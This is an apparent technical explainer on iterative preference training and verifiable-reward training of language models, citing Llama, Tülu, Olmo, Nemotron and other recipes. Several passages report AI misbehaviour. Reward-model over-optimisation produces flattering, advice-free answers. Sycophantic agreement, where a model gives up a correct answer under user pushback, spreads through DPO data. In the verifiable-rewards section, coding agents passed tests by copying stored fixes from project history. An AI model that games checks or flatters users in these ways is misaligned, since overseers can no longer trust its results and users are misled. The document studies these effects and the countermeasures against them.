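| Llama 3, 2024 | 6 | human comparisons, all for the reward model and the latest for DPO | rejection sampling, SFT and DPO | the pretrained checkpoint |

### Why a reward model needs fresh answers

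The KL penalty slows the policy's drift towards answers that the reward model can't score reliably, but doesn't stop the drift. Past a certain point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Suppose the model can answer the panicking presenter in three ways. Annotators would give the blunt answer a reward of 1, the warm answer 2, and a gushing answer full of flattery and no advice -2. The reference model writes a gushing answer only once in a thousand times, so the annotators have hardly seen one. The reward model has learned that warmer is better, and it gives the gushing answer a 3. The table shows the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, for several values of \(\beta\):

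| \(\beta\) | KL divergence from the reference model | Gushing answers | Average score from the reward model | Average score from annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference model) | 0 | 0.1% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.4% | 1.74 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 1.3% | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 22.8% | 2.22 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 6.66 | 97.8% | 2.98 | -1.91 |

Both scores rise at first. The annotators' score starts to fall between a \(\beta\) of 0.5 and 0.2, but the reward model's score does not reflect this decline.

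A new round can correct this. Annotators will see about 456 gushing answers in 1,000 pairs from the policy with \(\beta\) at 0.2, compared with about two in 1,000 pairs from the reference model, and will reject nearly all those paired with something better. Once the reward model gives the gushing answer its true score, training from the reference model with the same \(\beta\) produces a policy that gives the warm answer 99% of the time.

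Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, so they could check a policy's true score at any point while it trained against a smaller reward model. More training data and larger reward models both reduced over-optimisation, while policy size did not change the shape of the true-score curve.

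Wolf and colleagues extended this design to four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the team trained a new reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. The team repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

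After a single round, the true score collapsed as the policy moved away from the SFT model, and became negative at a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences, as long as each policy had started from the SFT model. The reward model's scores had also moved closer to the gold model's, but a small gap remained.

Over-optimisation is easy to produce in this experiment because the reward models are tiny and the KL penalty is weak. The penalty's coefficient is 0.0001, compared with 0.005 to 0.01 for Llama 2, although the coefficients aren't strictly comparable because the reward scales differ. Developers with larger reward models and stronger penalties would probably gain less from correcting the reward model.

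### What to carry over

A developer who continues from the last policy saves the work that went into it, but also weakens the KL penalty. Suppose each round uses the previous policy as its reference model. The exact solution to the penalised objective then gives

\[
\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_K(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)
\]

after \(K\) rounds with reward models \(r_1\) to \(r_K\). If the reward model never changes, this is the same as a single round with \(\beta\) divided by \(K\). In the example above, ten rounds with \(\beta\) at 1 would take the policy to the bottom row of the table, where it gushes 98% of the time, even though each round looks cautious by itself. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, prove the corresponding result for DPO and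 IPO. If training finds the exact optimum at each stage, the effects of successive datasets add up, and their order makes no difference.

Real training isn't exact, and in practice a bad round can do lasting harm. Wolf and colleagues compared policies that continued from the previous round with ones that restarted from the SFT model, using the same rule for choosing the reward model's data. The restarted policies improved in every round. The continued policies over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety, since a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time has little left to explore.

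They also tried starting each round from weights partway between those the previous round started and ended with. Results improved steadily, but after four rounds they were still worse than those from restarting, and the method didn't fix the worst runs. The method did better with a reward model of 160 million parameters, so continuing from earlier weights may be safer with the much larger reward models that laboratories use. Nvidia continued from the previous model in each of Nemotron-4's preference rounds.

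In the fourth round, reward models trained on all the comparisons collected so far gave better results than those trained only on the latest 1,000. Wolf and colleagues also tried to preserve the older information with less computation, by averaging the scores or the weights of successive reward models. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging did no better than using the latest reward model alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores came close to training on all the data.

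Meta learned a similar lesson from Llama 2, where each version up to the third trained only on answers from the version before it. The third version was better overall but worse than its predecessors at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. *Llama 2* reports that this improved performance considerably, but gives no figures.

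### Batches, risk and separate teams

Lambert suspects that laboratories work in rounds mostly for practical reasons. In Interconnects, he points out that annotation companies deliver data in batches, so a team can train on the first batch while it waits for the next. A series of small runs also carries less risk than one large run at the end, because the team can see whether the model is on track.

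Another reason, given by a member of the Llama 3 team whom Lambert quotes, is that a simple loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO made results reproducible and let groups working on coding or mathematics develop their data separately and feed it into the same process. This may also partly explain why Meta preferred DPO to PPO, since an algorithm that every group can run without much tuning is useful even if it isn't the strongest.

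When training is done in stages, the SFT model with the best scores may not be the best starting point for preference training. According to Lambert's summary, Apple's team therefore also used a reward model to pick the best of several answers from each SFT model. The result indicated how much reinforcement learning could still improve that model.

If Lambert is right, laboratories might well keep working in rounds even when one large batch would give an equally good model. The number of rounds in a published recipe is therefore weak evidence that rounds improve the model.

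### Testing rounds with the amount of data fixed

We can't tell from the published recipes how much of the improvement came from repeating rounds and how much came from more and better data. Over Llama 3's six rounds, Meta collected more comparisons, made the prompts harder, adjusted the mix of data and gave annotators feedback. Llama 2's reward models became more accurate with each week's comparisons and were still improving when the last were added. Later versions would probably have been better even if every answer being compared had come from the original model.

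Bai and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained one reward model on comparisons of answers from their early models, and another on the same number of comparisons drawn equally from early, intermediate and later models. They then trained a policy with each, using the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. So collecting a fixed number of human labels over several generations of a model can work better than collecting them all on the first. The test covered only helpfulness and used 2022 models.

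The simulation by Wolf and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Two of their setups kept the reward model's training set the same size in every round, one by using only the latest pairs and the other by sampling from all rounds. Both did much better in round four than in round one, particularly at high KL divergences, where the first-round policies had collapsed. The prompts also appear to have been the same throughout, so the newer answers are the most likely cause of the improvement.

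Quantity mattered too. The setup that kept all the pairs had four times as many by the fourth round, and it did best, especially at moderate KL divergences. But it also had newer answers. Measuring how much each contributed would have required another reward model trained on 4,000 pairs of answers from the original SFT model.

Rounds might also help just by dividing the training into stages, with a new reference model each time. Tamine and colleagues tested this without collecting any new answers. They split UltraFeedback into nine parts by prompt source and used IPO to train a 135-million-parameter model. They compared training on all nine parts together with training on one part at a time, using the model from each stage as the starting point and reference model for the next.

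| Number of sources | Held-out pairs that the two models ranked differently | Difference compared with that between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.20 times |
| 6 | 2.2% | 1.28 times |
| 9 | 3.0% | 1.43 times |

The two methods differed only slightly more than two runs of the same method did. Dividing a fixed dataset into stages therefore seems to change little, and any benefit of training in rounds must come mostly from the data developers collect between rounds.

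This is a narrow test, though. It used the smallest of the team's four models and measured how the trained models ranked 512 pairs of existing answers, not the quality of the answers they wrote. Tang and colleagues found that ranking ability and answer quality are only weakly related.

The closest recent equivalent with DPO is the set of semi-online experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, which kept the prompts the same but varied how often the model wrote new answers. In mathematics, an automatic check labelled the answers, so better annotators can't explain the gain over offline DPO. Generating new answers every 100 updates was enough to produce that gain, which suggests that a few refreshes can provide most of the benefit.

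### Where the gains level off

In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, most methods improved little after the third round. As the reward model approaches the gold model, each new batch has fewer errors to correct. With human annotators, improvement could level off earlier or later, because people disagree with one another, while the gold model's labels are consistent. Lambert compared the published recipes in 2024 and found that they used four to six rounds of preference training, but he found no evidence of whether there was a limit to the gains.

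The rounds are not guaranteed to converge. Ideally, a team would reach a reward model that stays the same when it is retrained on answers from the policy trained with it. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges to such a point. The theorem requires, among other things, that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers, and PPO doesn't generally meet this condition.

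An extra round can also damage abilities that its data doesn't cover. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes three rounds of training to reduce faulty answers, such as ones that repeat themselves, in a 27-billion-parameter model that reads text byte by byte. When the developers went straight to DPO, the share of faulty answers fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7% and the average answer became three times as long. Fine-tuning on selected answers before DPO restored the accuracy.

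By the third round, only 0.2% of answers were faulty, but the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered. Its median reasoning length was 28 characters, compared with 136 and 210 in the two earlier rounds. The developers have deleted the weights and kept only the logs, so this is closer to an anecdote than an experiment. It still suggests that SFT within each round does more than prepare the model for DPO, and that developers who measure only the fault they are correcting may run one round too many.

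The team behind Ling, a 300-billion-parameter model, had a milder version of the problem. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes two phases of DPO, each with several iterations and the same kind of SFT term that Meta used. The team found problems with the clarity and structure of the answers, particularly when users had asked for a certain format. It added another DPO phase for formatting alone, in which the loss covered only the parts of each answer that concerned the format. Otherwise DPO would have penalised sound reasoning in a rejected answer whose only fault was its layout.

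A special round of this kind trains formatting as a separate skill, and some newer recipes separate skills further. In the online edition of his book, Lambert says these recipes use fewer successive versions of one model and more specialist models, which developers train separately and then merge.

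## Training later rounds on model-written answers and labels

A later round of training needs new answers and new labels, and a model can supply both. In 2022, OpenAI paid contractors for InstructGPT's demonstrations and for every comparison. In 2024, Nvidia had models produce nearly all of its data. Model output is so cheap that a developer can generate far more than it needs and keep only the best, so the result depends on how well the developer can identify the best answers.

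### Rejection sampling

Suppose a model writes a good answer to a type of prompt 20% of the time. If a developer samples ten answers, the chance that at least one is good is \(1-0.8^{10}\), or 89%. In rejection sampling, the developer uses a reward model or another scorer to look for a good answer, then trains the original model on it so that its first answer is more likely to be good.

The scorer makes mistakes, though. Suppose it passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and the developer keeps one passing answer at random. If 20 out of 100 answers are good, 18 good ones and 16 bad ones pass, so the kept answer is good only 53% of the time. Drawing a hundred answers instead of ten doesn't raise that percentage, because the mix of good and bad answers among those that pass stays the same. A better scorer that passed only 5% of bad answers would raise it to 82%.

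An imperfect scorer produces the worst training data for hard prompts, where the model most needs help. If only 2% of the model's answers are good, the original scorer passes about 11 bad answers for every good one, so the kept answer is good 8% of the time.

Most reward models give graded scores, so developers usually take the highest-scoring answer. Lambert reports that successful recipes have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, but that laboratories have published few other details. He describes keeping either the top answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. In his example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the top five overall keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another.

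Choosing across prompts has the further problem that reward scores have no absolute meaning. A score of 0.7 on one prompt may not mean the same as 0.7 on another.

The kept answers become SFT data for the next model. Alternatively, the developer can pair the best answer with the worst and run DPO, which is less affected by the scorer's mistakes. With the first scorer above, 47% of the SFT examples would be bad answers, and the model would learn to copy them. If the developer pairs a passing answer with a failing one, only 1.4% of the pairs have a bad answer chosen over a good one. In about half the pairs, a good answer is chosen over a bad one. Nearly all the rest contain two bad answers, which add noise but don't teach the model to prefer bad answers to good ones.

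### AI judges and written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in this kind of training, according to Lambert. It starts from a list of written principles, the constitution, and uses them in two ways:

1. To make SFT data, the model answers a prompt, then revises its answer to fit a principle drawn from the list, such as one about truthfulness or encouraging violence. It repeats this with other principles, and the developer keeps the last revision.
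2. To make preference labels, a model reads a prompt, some of the principles and two answers marked A and B, and picks the answer that fits better. Early versions compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two letters. Newer judges usually write out their reasoning first.

The developer then trains a reward model on the labels and runs reinforcement learning as usual.

People still decide what counts as a good answer, but they write it down once as a set of principles instead of making thousands of separate judgements. For the panicking presenter, a principle about acknowledging distress would favour the warm answer, and one about brevity would favour the blunt one. A developer who changes a principle can have a model relabel the whole dataset, whereas human annotators would need new instructions and have to be paid again. But the model still has to interpret the principles, and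 its biases can affect every label.

### How Nemotron-4, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 got their pairs

Published recipes differ in who writes the answers and how the developers decide which one to mark as chosen:

| Model | Who wrote the answers | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | several of Nvidia's intermediate models | automatic checks, an AI judge, later a reward model |
| Tülu 3 | a pool of models, sometimes including Tülu's own SFT model | GPT-4o's ratings |
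| Olmo 3 Think | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | model size |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | the same two models for about half, a pool of 23 for most of the rest | model size, or GPT-4.1 |

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that over 98% of Nvidia's SFT and preference data was synthetic. People annotated only about 20,000 examples. Nvidia used half of these for SFT and the other half to train the reward model that later ranked the synthetic answers, so human annotation had more influence than its small share of the data suggests.

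When a prompt had a known answer or a checkable instruction, Nvidia used a program to pick the correct answer. For other prompts, it first used an AI judge, which compared each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. This removes pairs that the judge decides by position, but it can't correct a bias towards length or style, because swapping the answers changes neither.

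Nvidia later replaced the AI judge with its reward model. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the AI judge 54%, little better than guessing. The judge seems to have been weak, since three GPT-4 models scored 70–75% on these pairs in the same report. The gap therefore probably overstates the advantage of reward models over AI judges in general.

For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute drew four models at random from a pool to answer each prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the answer with the highest average as the chosen answer and picked the rejected answer at random from those with lower averages. For some prompts, one of the two answers came from Tülu's SFT model. *Tulu 3* reports that including these pairs improved the average result.

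A "chosen" answer has won its comparison but may still break the prompt's instructions. The team generated about 66,000 pairs for prompts with precise instructions, such as a required format, and used a program to check the chosen answers. Only about 26,000 followed the instructions. Adding just these verified pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the overall average, so the team used the unverified set in its final mixture.

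The team also built nearly 20,000 pairs that needed no judge, because it already knew what was wrong with each rejected answer. It started with a prompt, its instructions and a good answer, and had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt with one instruction relaxed. An answer to the relaxed prompt then served as the rejected answer to the original. If the original prompt asks for three paragraphs in lower case, the rejected answer might have three paragraphs with ordinary capitals. These pairs raised the IFEval score significantly, with little effect on the average score.

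Olmo 3 Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was trained on preference pairs from two Qwen3 models. For 200,000 prompts, the larger model wrote every chosen answer and the smaller one every rejected answer, so no judge was used. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that few models with open reasoning were available, so the team couldn't assemble a varied pool like Tülu's. The team filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, since mistakes in the rejected answers might provide a useful contrast.

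More SFT on the larger Qwen model's answers hurt Olmo 3 Think's performance, but using DPO on pairs of the same kind of answers and worse ones helped. On the 7-billion-parameter version, DPO raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 57.6 to 62.7, and on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 67.8 to 75.1. It lowered the MATH score from 94.4 to 92.4 and the IFEval score from 77.9 to 75.9.

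For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the team could use both methods. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks the model's preference data down into 125,000 pairs labelled by model size, 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 chose between answers from the larger pool, and 10,000 longer conversations.

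### One model as writer and judge

All these recipes rely on a separate judge or on a rule about which model is better. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a single model write the answers and score them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, which they had checked against human rankings. Each later round then had four steps:

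1. A fixed Llama 2 chat model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times, and the code averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless they tie, and the team trains the model on these pairs with DPO.

There were 3,964 pairs in the first self-rewarding round and 6,942 in the second.

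| Model | Agreement with human rankings when judging | AlpacaEval 2, not length-corrected | Answer length, relative to the model before self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 65.1% | | |
| SFT on answers and judging | 78.7% | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| After one self-rewarding round | 80.4% | 15.4 | 1.4 |
| After two self-rewarding rounds | 81.7% | 20.4 | 2.3 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers. Length could account for much of this gain, since GPT-4 Turbo's own uncorrected win rate was 41 points higher when it was told to be detailed than when it was told to be concise. It probably doesn't account for all of the gain, because the researchers also preferred the later models more often when they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. The models didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning on AlpacaEval.

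The model also became better at judging answers, mostly before it began to reward itself. Training on the judging examples, which relied on human rankings, added 13.6 points of agreement with people, and the two self-rewarding rounds added 3.0. Changing the scoring prompt had a larger effect than either, lowering the SFT model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 26.6%.

In a related test, Yuan and colleagues added only the best answers to the SFT data. This didn't help, but preference pairs did, perhaps because pairs tolerate more scoring mistakes.

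The method assumes that the model becomes a better judge in each round, as *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) states. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the labels, and the policy starts to exploit the judge's faults. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore has the model also rate its own judgements and train on those ratings, with a correction for length.

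*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) finds that the model's best and worst answers become more alike over several rounds. DPO then has almost no difference to learn from, and training stalls. The paper proposes taking rejected answers from an earlier model and chosen ones from a temporary, more advanced model.

A simplified version of self-rewarding makes the basic difficulty easier to see. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. With the current model \(\pi_t\) as the reference, the exact solution to the penalised objective is

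\[
\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\beta}\Big)=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}
\]

With \(\beta\) at 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose there is one right answer and one wrong one. If the model starts out right 60% of the time, it will be right 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If it starts at 40%, it will fall to 31%, 16% and 4%. This training makes a model more consistent, which helps only when its most likely answer is already good. Having the model write out its judgements may expose mistakes that its probabilities don't reflect, but it adds no outside information.

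### Human labels against AI labels

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1, sometimes over $10, while an AI label costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisier but less biased than AI labels.

Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two kinds of answer, but an AI judge prefers it only 30% of the time. For $100, a developer could buy 100 human labels or 10,000 AI labels. The human labels would give an estimate of 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points, while the AI labels would give 30%, with a margin of about one point. The AI estimate is far more precise, but it is wrong about which kind of answer most people prefer, and buying more AI labels would only make the developer more confident in it.

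*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also defines bias as any difference between the AI judge's probability of preferring an answer and people's. It considers datasets with both human and AI labels. In the example, 100 human labels would be enough for the developer to find the judge's bias and correct for it in the 10,000 AI labels.

Evidence from actual training is thinner. According to Yuan and colleagues, a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues found that human and AI feedback worked about equally well. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, models trained on GPT-4's labels for AlpacaFarm scored 0.7 points higher than models trained on human labels, but there were twice as many GPT-4 labels. The Tülu 3 team got better results after regenerating HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset, with its own method. The team replaced the answers as well as the labels,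 so this doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels were better.

Lambert says no focused study has tested the balance between human and AI labels across a broad range of tasks. Early work, mostly on chat, found that AI labels could replace human ones. Some later work got the best results by sending difficult cases to people and the rest to an AI judge. Lambert also reports that leading labs still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, though outsiders can't check how much difference it makes.

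AI labels are clearly the place to start for a developer with little money. Average benchmark scores are a poor way to decide whether those labels are enough, because the AI labeller's biases may not lower the scores, and may even raise them if the benchmark uses a similar model as its judge.

### Traits that pass through ordinary-looking pairs

Models that write the answers can also pass on habits that aren't visible in any single answer. Blank and colleagues studied one, sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly but changes its answer when the user objects. They tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with 11 objections such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake".

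The SFT version of Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time. This rose to 32% after DPO, and the later reinforcement-learning stage didn't undo the increase. The training pairs contained no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn, and in just 11 of those, the user corrected a fact, usually one the model had missed.

The cause was the choice of models to write the answers. In the pairs labelled by model size, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on those pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation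 in the trained model's rate.

Changing the preference loss made little difference. Six alternatives to DPO, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase. This suggests that preference training teaches a model the contrast between the two writers more than the chosen writer's habits alone.

Filtering didn't solve the problem either. The team looked for the pairs most responsible, using a method that had successfully removed other behaviours, but deleting up to 60,000 pairs had little effect. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

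The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged increased sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did, probably because their chosen answers came from many different models. The original Tülu 3 data, whose answers also came from a pool of models, slightly lowered sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt it with answers from the two Qwen models, the sycophancy rate more than doubled. Developers who plan to use only two models to write the answers should therefore test both for unwanted habits first, since they may not be able to filter those habits out later.

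### Model collapse and what filtering changes

If models keep training on the output of earlier models, small losses can add up. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, generated new text with it, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. In what they called model collapse, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original text, and rare kinds of content tended to disappear first.

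Chance alone can make a good but rare approach disappear. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to some prompt take an unusual but good approach, and the next model trains on 100 of its answers. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 takes that approach. If the next model stops using it, no later model will be trained on it either.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the damage depends on throwing away the old data. They analysed linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times the error of a model trained on the original data. If each generation's data joins everything collected before, the error after \(n\) generations is at most

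\[
1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}
\]

times the original error. This comes to 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.64. Shumailov and colleagues had also seen much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text. In Interconnects, Lambert called the worry about collapse "overblown" for the same reason.

Meta's recipe for Llama 3 kept the original material by restarting every round from the pretrained checkpoint and training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Self-rewarding training is closer to the risky case because each round continued from the previous model and used only the newest pairs. The experiment was too short to show what would happen over many rounds.

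These studies of collapse trained on generated data without selecting the better part of it. Filtering changes the outcome, because it pushes quality in a particular direction instead of letting it drift. To see how, take the scorer from the start of this section, which passes 90% of good answers and 20% of ordinary bad ones. Suppose there is also a small group of long, confident and wrong answers that it passes 95% of the time. The table shows what happens if each new model exactly copies the answers that pass:

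| Rounds | Good answers | Confident wrong answers | Other bad answers | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 36% |
| 1 | 51% | 5% | 44% | 60% |
| 2 | 77% | 9% | 15% | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 10% | 4% | 88% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | less than 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 85% | 15% | 0% | 91% |

Filtering works very well at first. But errors that the scorer rates highly become more common in every round, and after about five rounds they start to displace good answers. The pass rate rises throughout, as a reward model's score does in over-optimisation.

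Filtering can also reduce variety much faster than chance does. Suppose half of a model's answers are concise, half are detailed, and all are good, but the scorer rates the detailed ones slightly higher. If the developer keeps the best of ten, a concise answer survives only when all ten are concise, which happens about once in 1,000 prompts. One round of training on these answers could almost eliminate the concise style. Keeping several good answers to each prompt would preserve more variety, but finding the confident wrong answers requires people or a program to check a sample of those the scorer has passed.

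## When checkable rewards and specialist teachers replace preference labels

Repeated filtering fails when the scorer can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one. An automatic check can tell them apart on a GSM8K problem. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used such checks as verifiable rewards in a short reinforcement-learning stage after DPO, with about 10,000 prompts. Within two years, verifiable rewards had become central to post-training.

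### Four answers to one problem

The usual algorithm for this training is GRPO. Suppose the model writes four solutions to the problem about the girl selling clips and arrives at 72, 24, 96 and 60. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation:

\[
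A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}
\]

The standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets -0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update works much as in PPO, with a limit on how far the probabilities can move. GRPO needs no value function because it uses the group's average to estimate the expected reward.

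If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, its four answers include both right and wrong ones in 68% of cases. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, that figure is only 4%, or 15% if the model writes 16 answers instead of four.

Developers therefore select prompts by difficulty. For one coding run described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia removed every problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts. That left only 3,500 problems, but training on them added 2.4 points on LiveCodeBench.

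### Prompts and checkers in place of pairs

To use GRPO, a developer needs prompts and a way to check the answers, but no labelled pairs. The policy generates both the good and bad answers during training, so they always come from a fairly recent version of it.

With checkable rewards, the work moves from labelling answers to building checkers. A maths problem may need only a stored number to check against, while a programming problem needs tests. For one set of 2,847 competition problems in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a program receives a reward of 1 if it earns full credit and 0 otherwise. Tasks for agents (models that use tools over many steps) need a working environment. Xiaomi assembled about 120,000 coding tasks for its MiMo-V2-Flash model, many of them from real bug reports, and its automated system for setting up the software succeeded 70% of the time.

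A model can also pass a check without solving the problem. Nvidia's coding agents had to repair faults in public software, but the project's stored history sometimes still contained the correct repair, and an agent could pass the tests by copying it. Nvidia deleted the later history from each project and blocked the commands that could download it again.

Some rewards that developers call verifiable also depend on an AI judge. Nvidia used one to decide whether answers to maths and science questions were correct. Comparing an answer with a known solution is easier than deciding which of two essays is better, but the judge can still make mistakes.

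### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the largest part of post-training. DeepSeek had already trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a base model, without any SFT. Lambert describes the recipe for R1 itself in four stages:

1. DeepSeek ran SFT on reasoning samples that R1-Zero had written, after filtering them heavily.
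2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the benchmark scores stopped rising.
3. It used rejection sampling to collect about 800,000 answers and ran SFT on them. About three-quarters were for reasoning problems and the rest for general requests.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on a mixture of prompts, using verifiable rewards for reasoning and reward models trained on preferences for general requests.

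Preference labels enter this recipe only in the last stage. In InstructGPT, they had supplied the reward for all the reinforcement learning.

### What DPO added to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute kept a separate DPO stage for Olmo 3 Think, between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Olmo 3*, most developers of reasoning models had left preference training out because they saw it as a way to match human values, not to improve ability. The Olmo team used it to improve ability, and its pairs don't record anyone's preferences because the larger model's response was always labelled as the better one.

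The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage. The last column is for Olmo 3.1, which the team made by continuing the same reinforcement-learning run. The average covers all 17 rows of results in the report.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Verifiable rewards, 750 steps | Verifiable rewards, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
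| IFEval (instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (harder instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Average | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

DPO added 2.0 points to the average, slightly more than the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning did, and provided most of the gain in coding. But it lowered both instruction-following scores, which reinforcement learning then raised well above their starting point.

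These scores can't show whether reinforcement learning would have reached the same level without DPO. In a separate test, the team found that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. This may be because DPO makes correct answers to hard problems more common, so more groups contain both right and wrong answers.

The AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 9.5 points with DPO, then fell back to exactly its starting value. Repeated evaluations of the same model typically vary by about 1.2 points, so noise can't explain the fall. Long training on other rewards apparently erased DPO's improvement in chat.

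### Specialists distilled into one model

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. The company's solution was to train the skills in separate models:

1. It ran SFT on millions of examples covering conversation, reasoning, coding and agent tasks.
2. It trained a set of specialists with reinforcement learning, each in one area such as mathematics, coding, web search or safety.
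3. It used the specialists as teachers for a single student model, which became the final product.

Any preference signal enters only in the second stage. For qualities such as helpfulness and safety, an AI judge scores each answer against detailed criteria and a reference answer, so the reward doesn't require comparing pairs of answers.

In the third stage, Xiaomi could have had the teachers write answers and run SFT on them. It used on-policy distillation instead, in which the student learns from its own answers:

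1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, for example a maths problem.
2. The training code passes the answer to the teacher for that subject.
3. The teacher writes nothing. It computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student wrote, in the same context.
4. The code compares the two models' probabilities for each token \(y_t\), given everything before it:

\[
A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}
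\]

5. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The student then writes new answers.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 1.1. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is -2.3. On average, these updates reduce the KL divergence between the student and the teacher. The KL penalty in ordinary preference training uses the same quantity, but with the reference model in place of the teacher.

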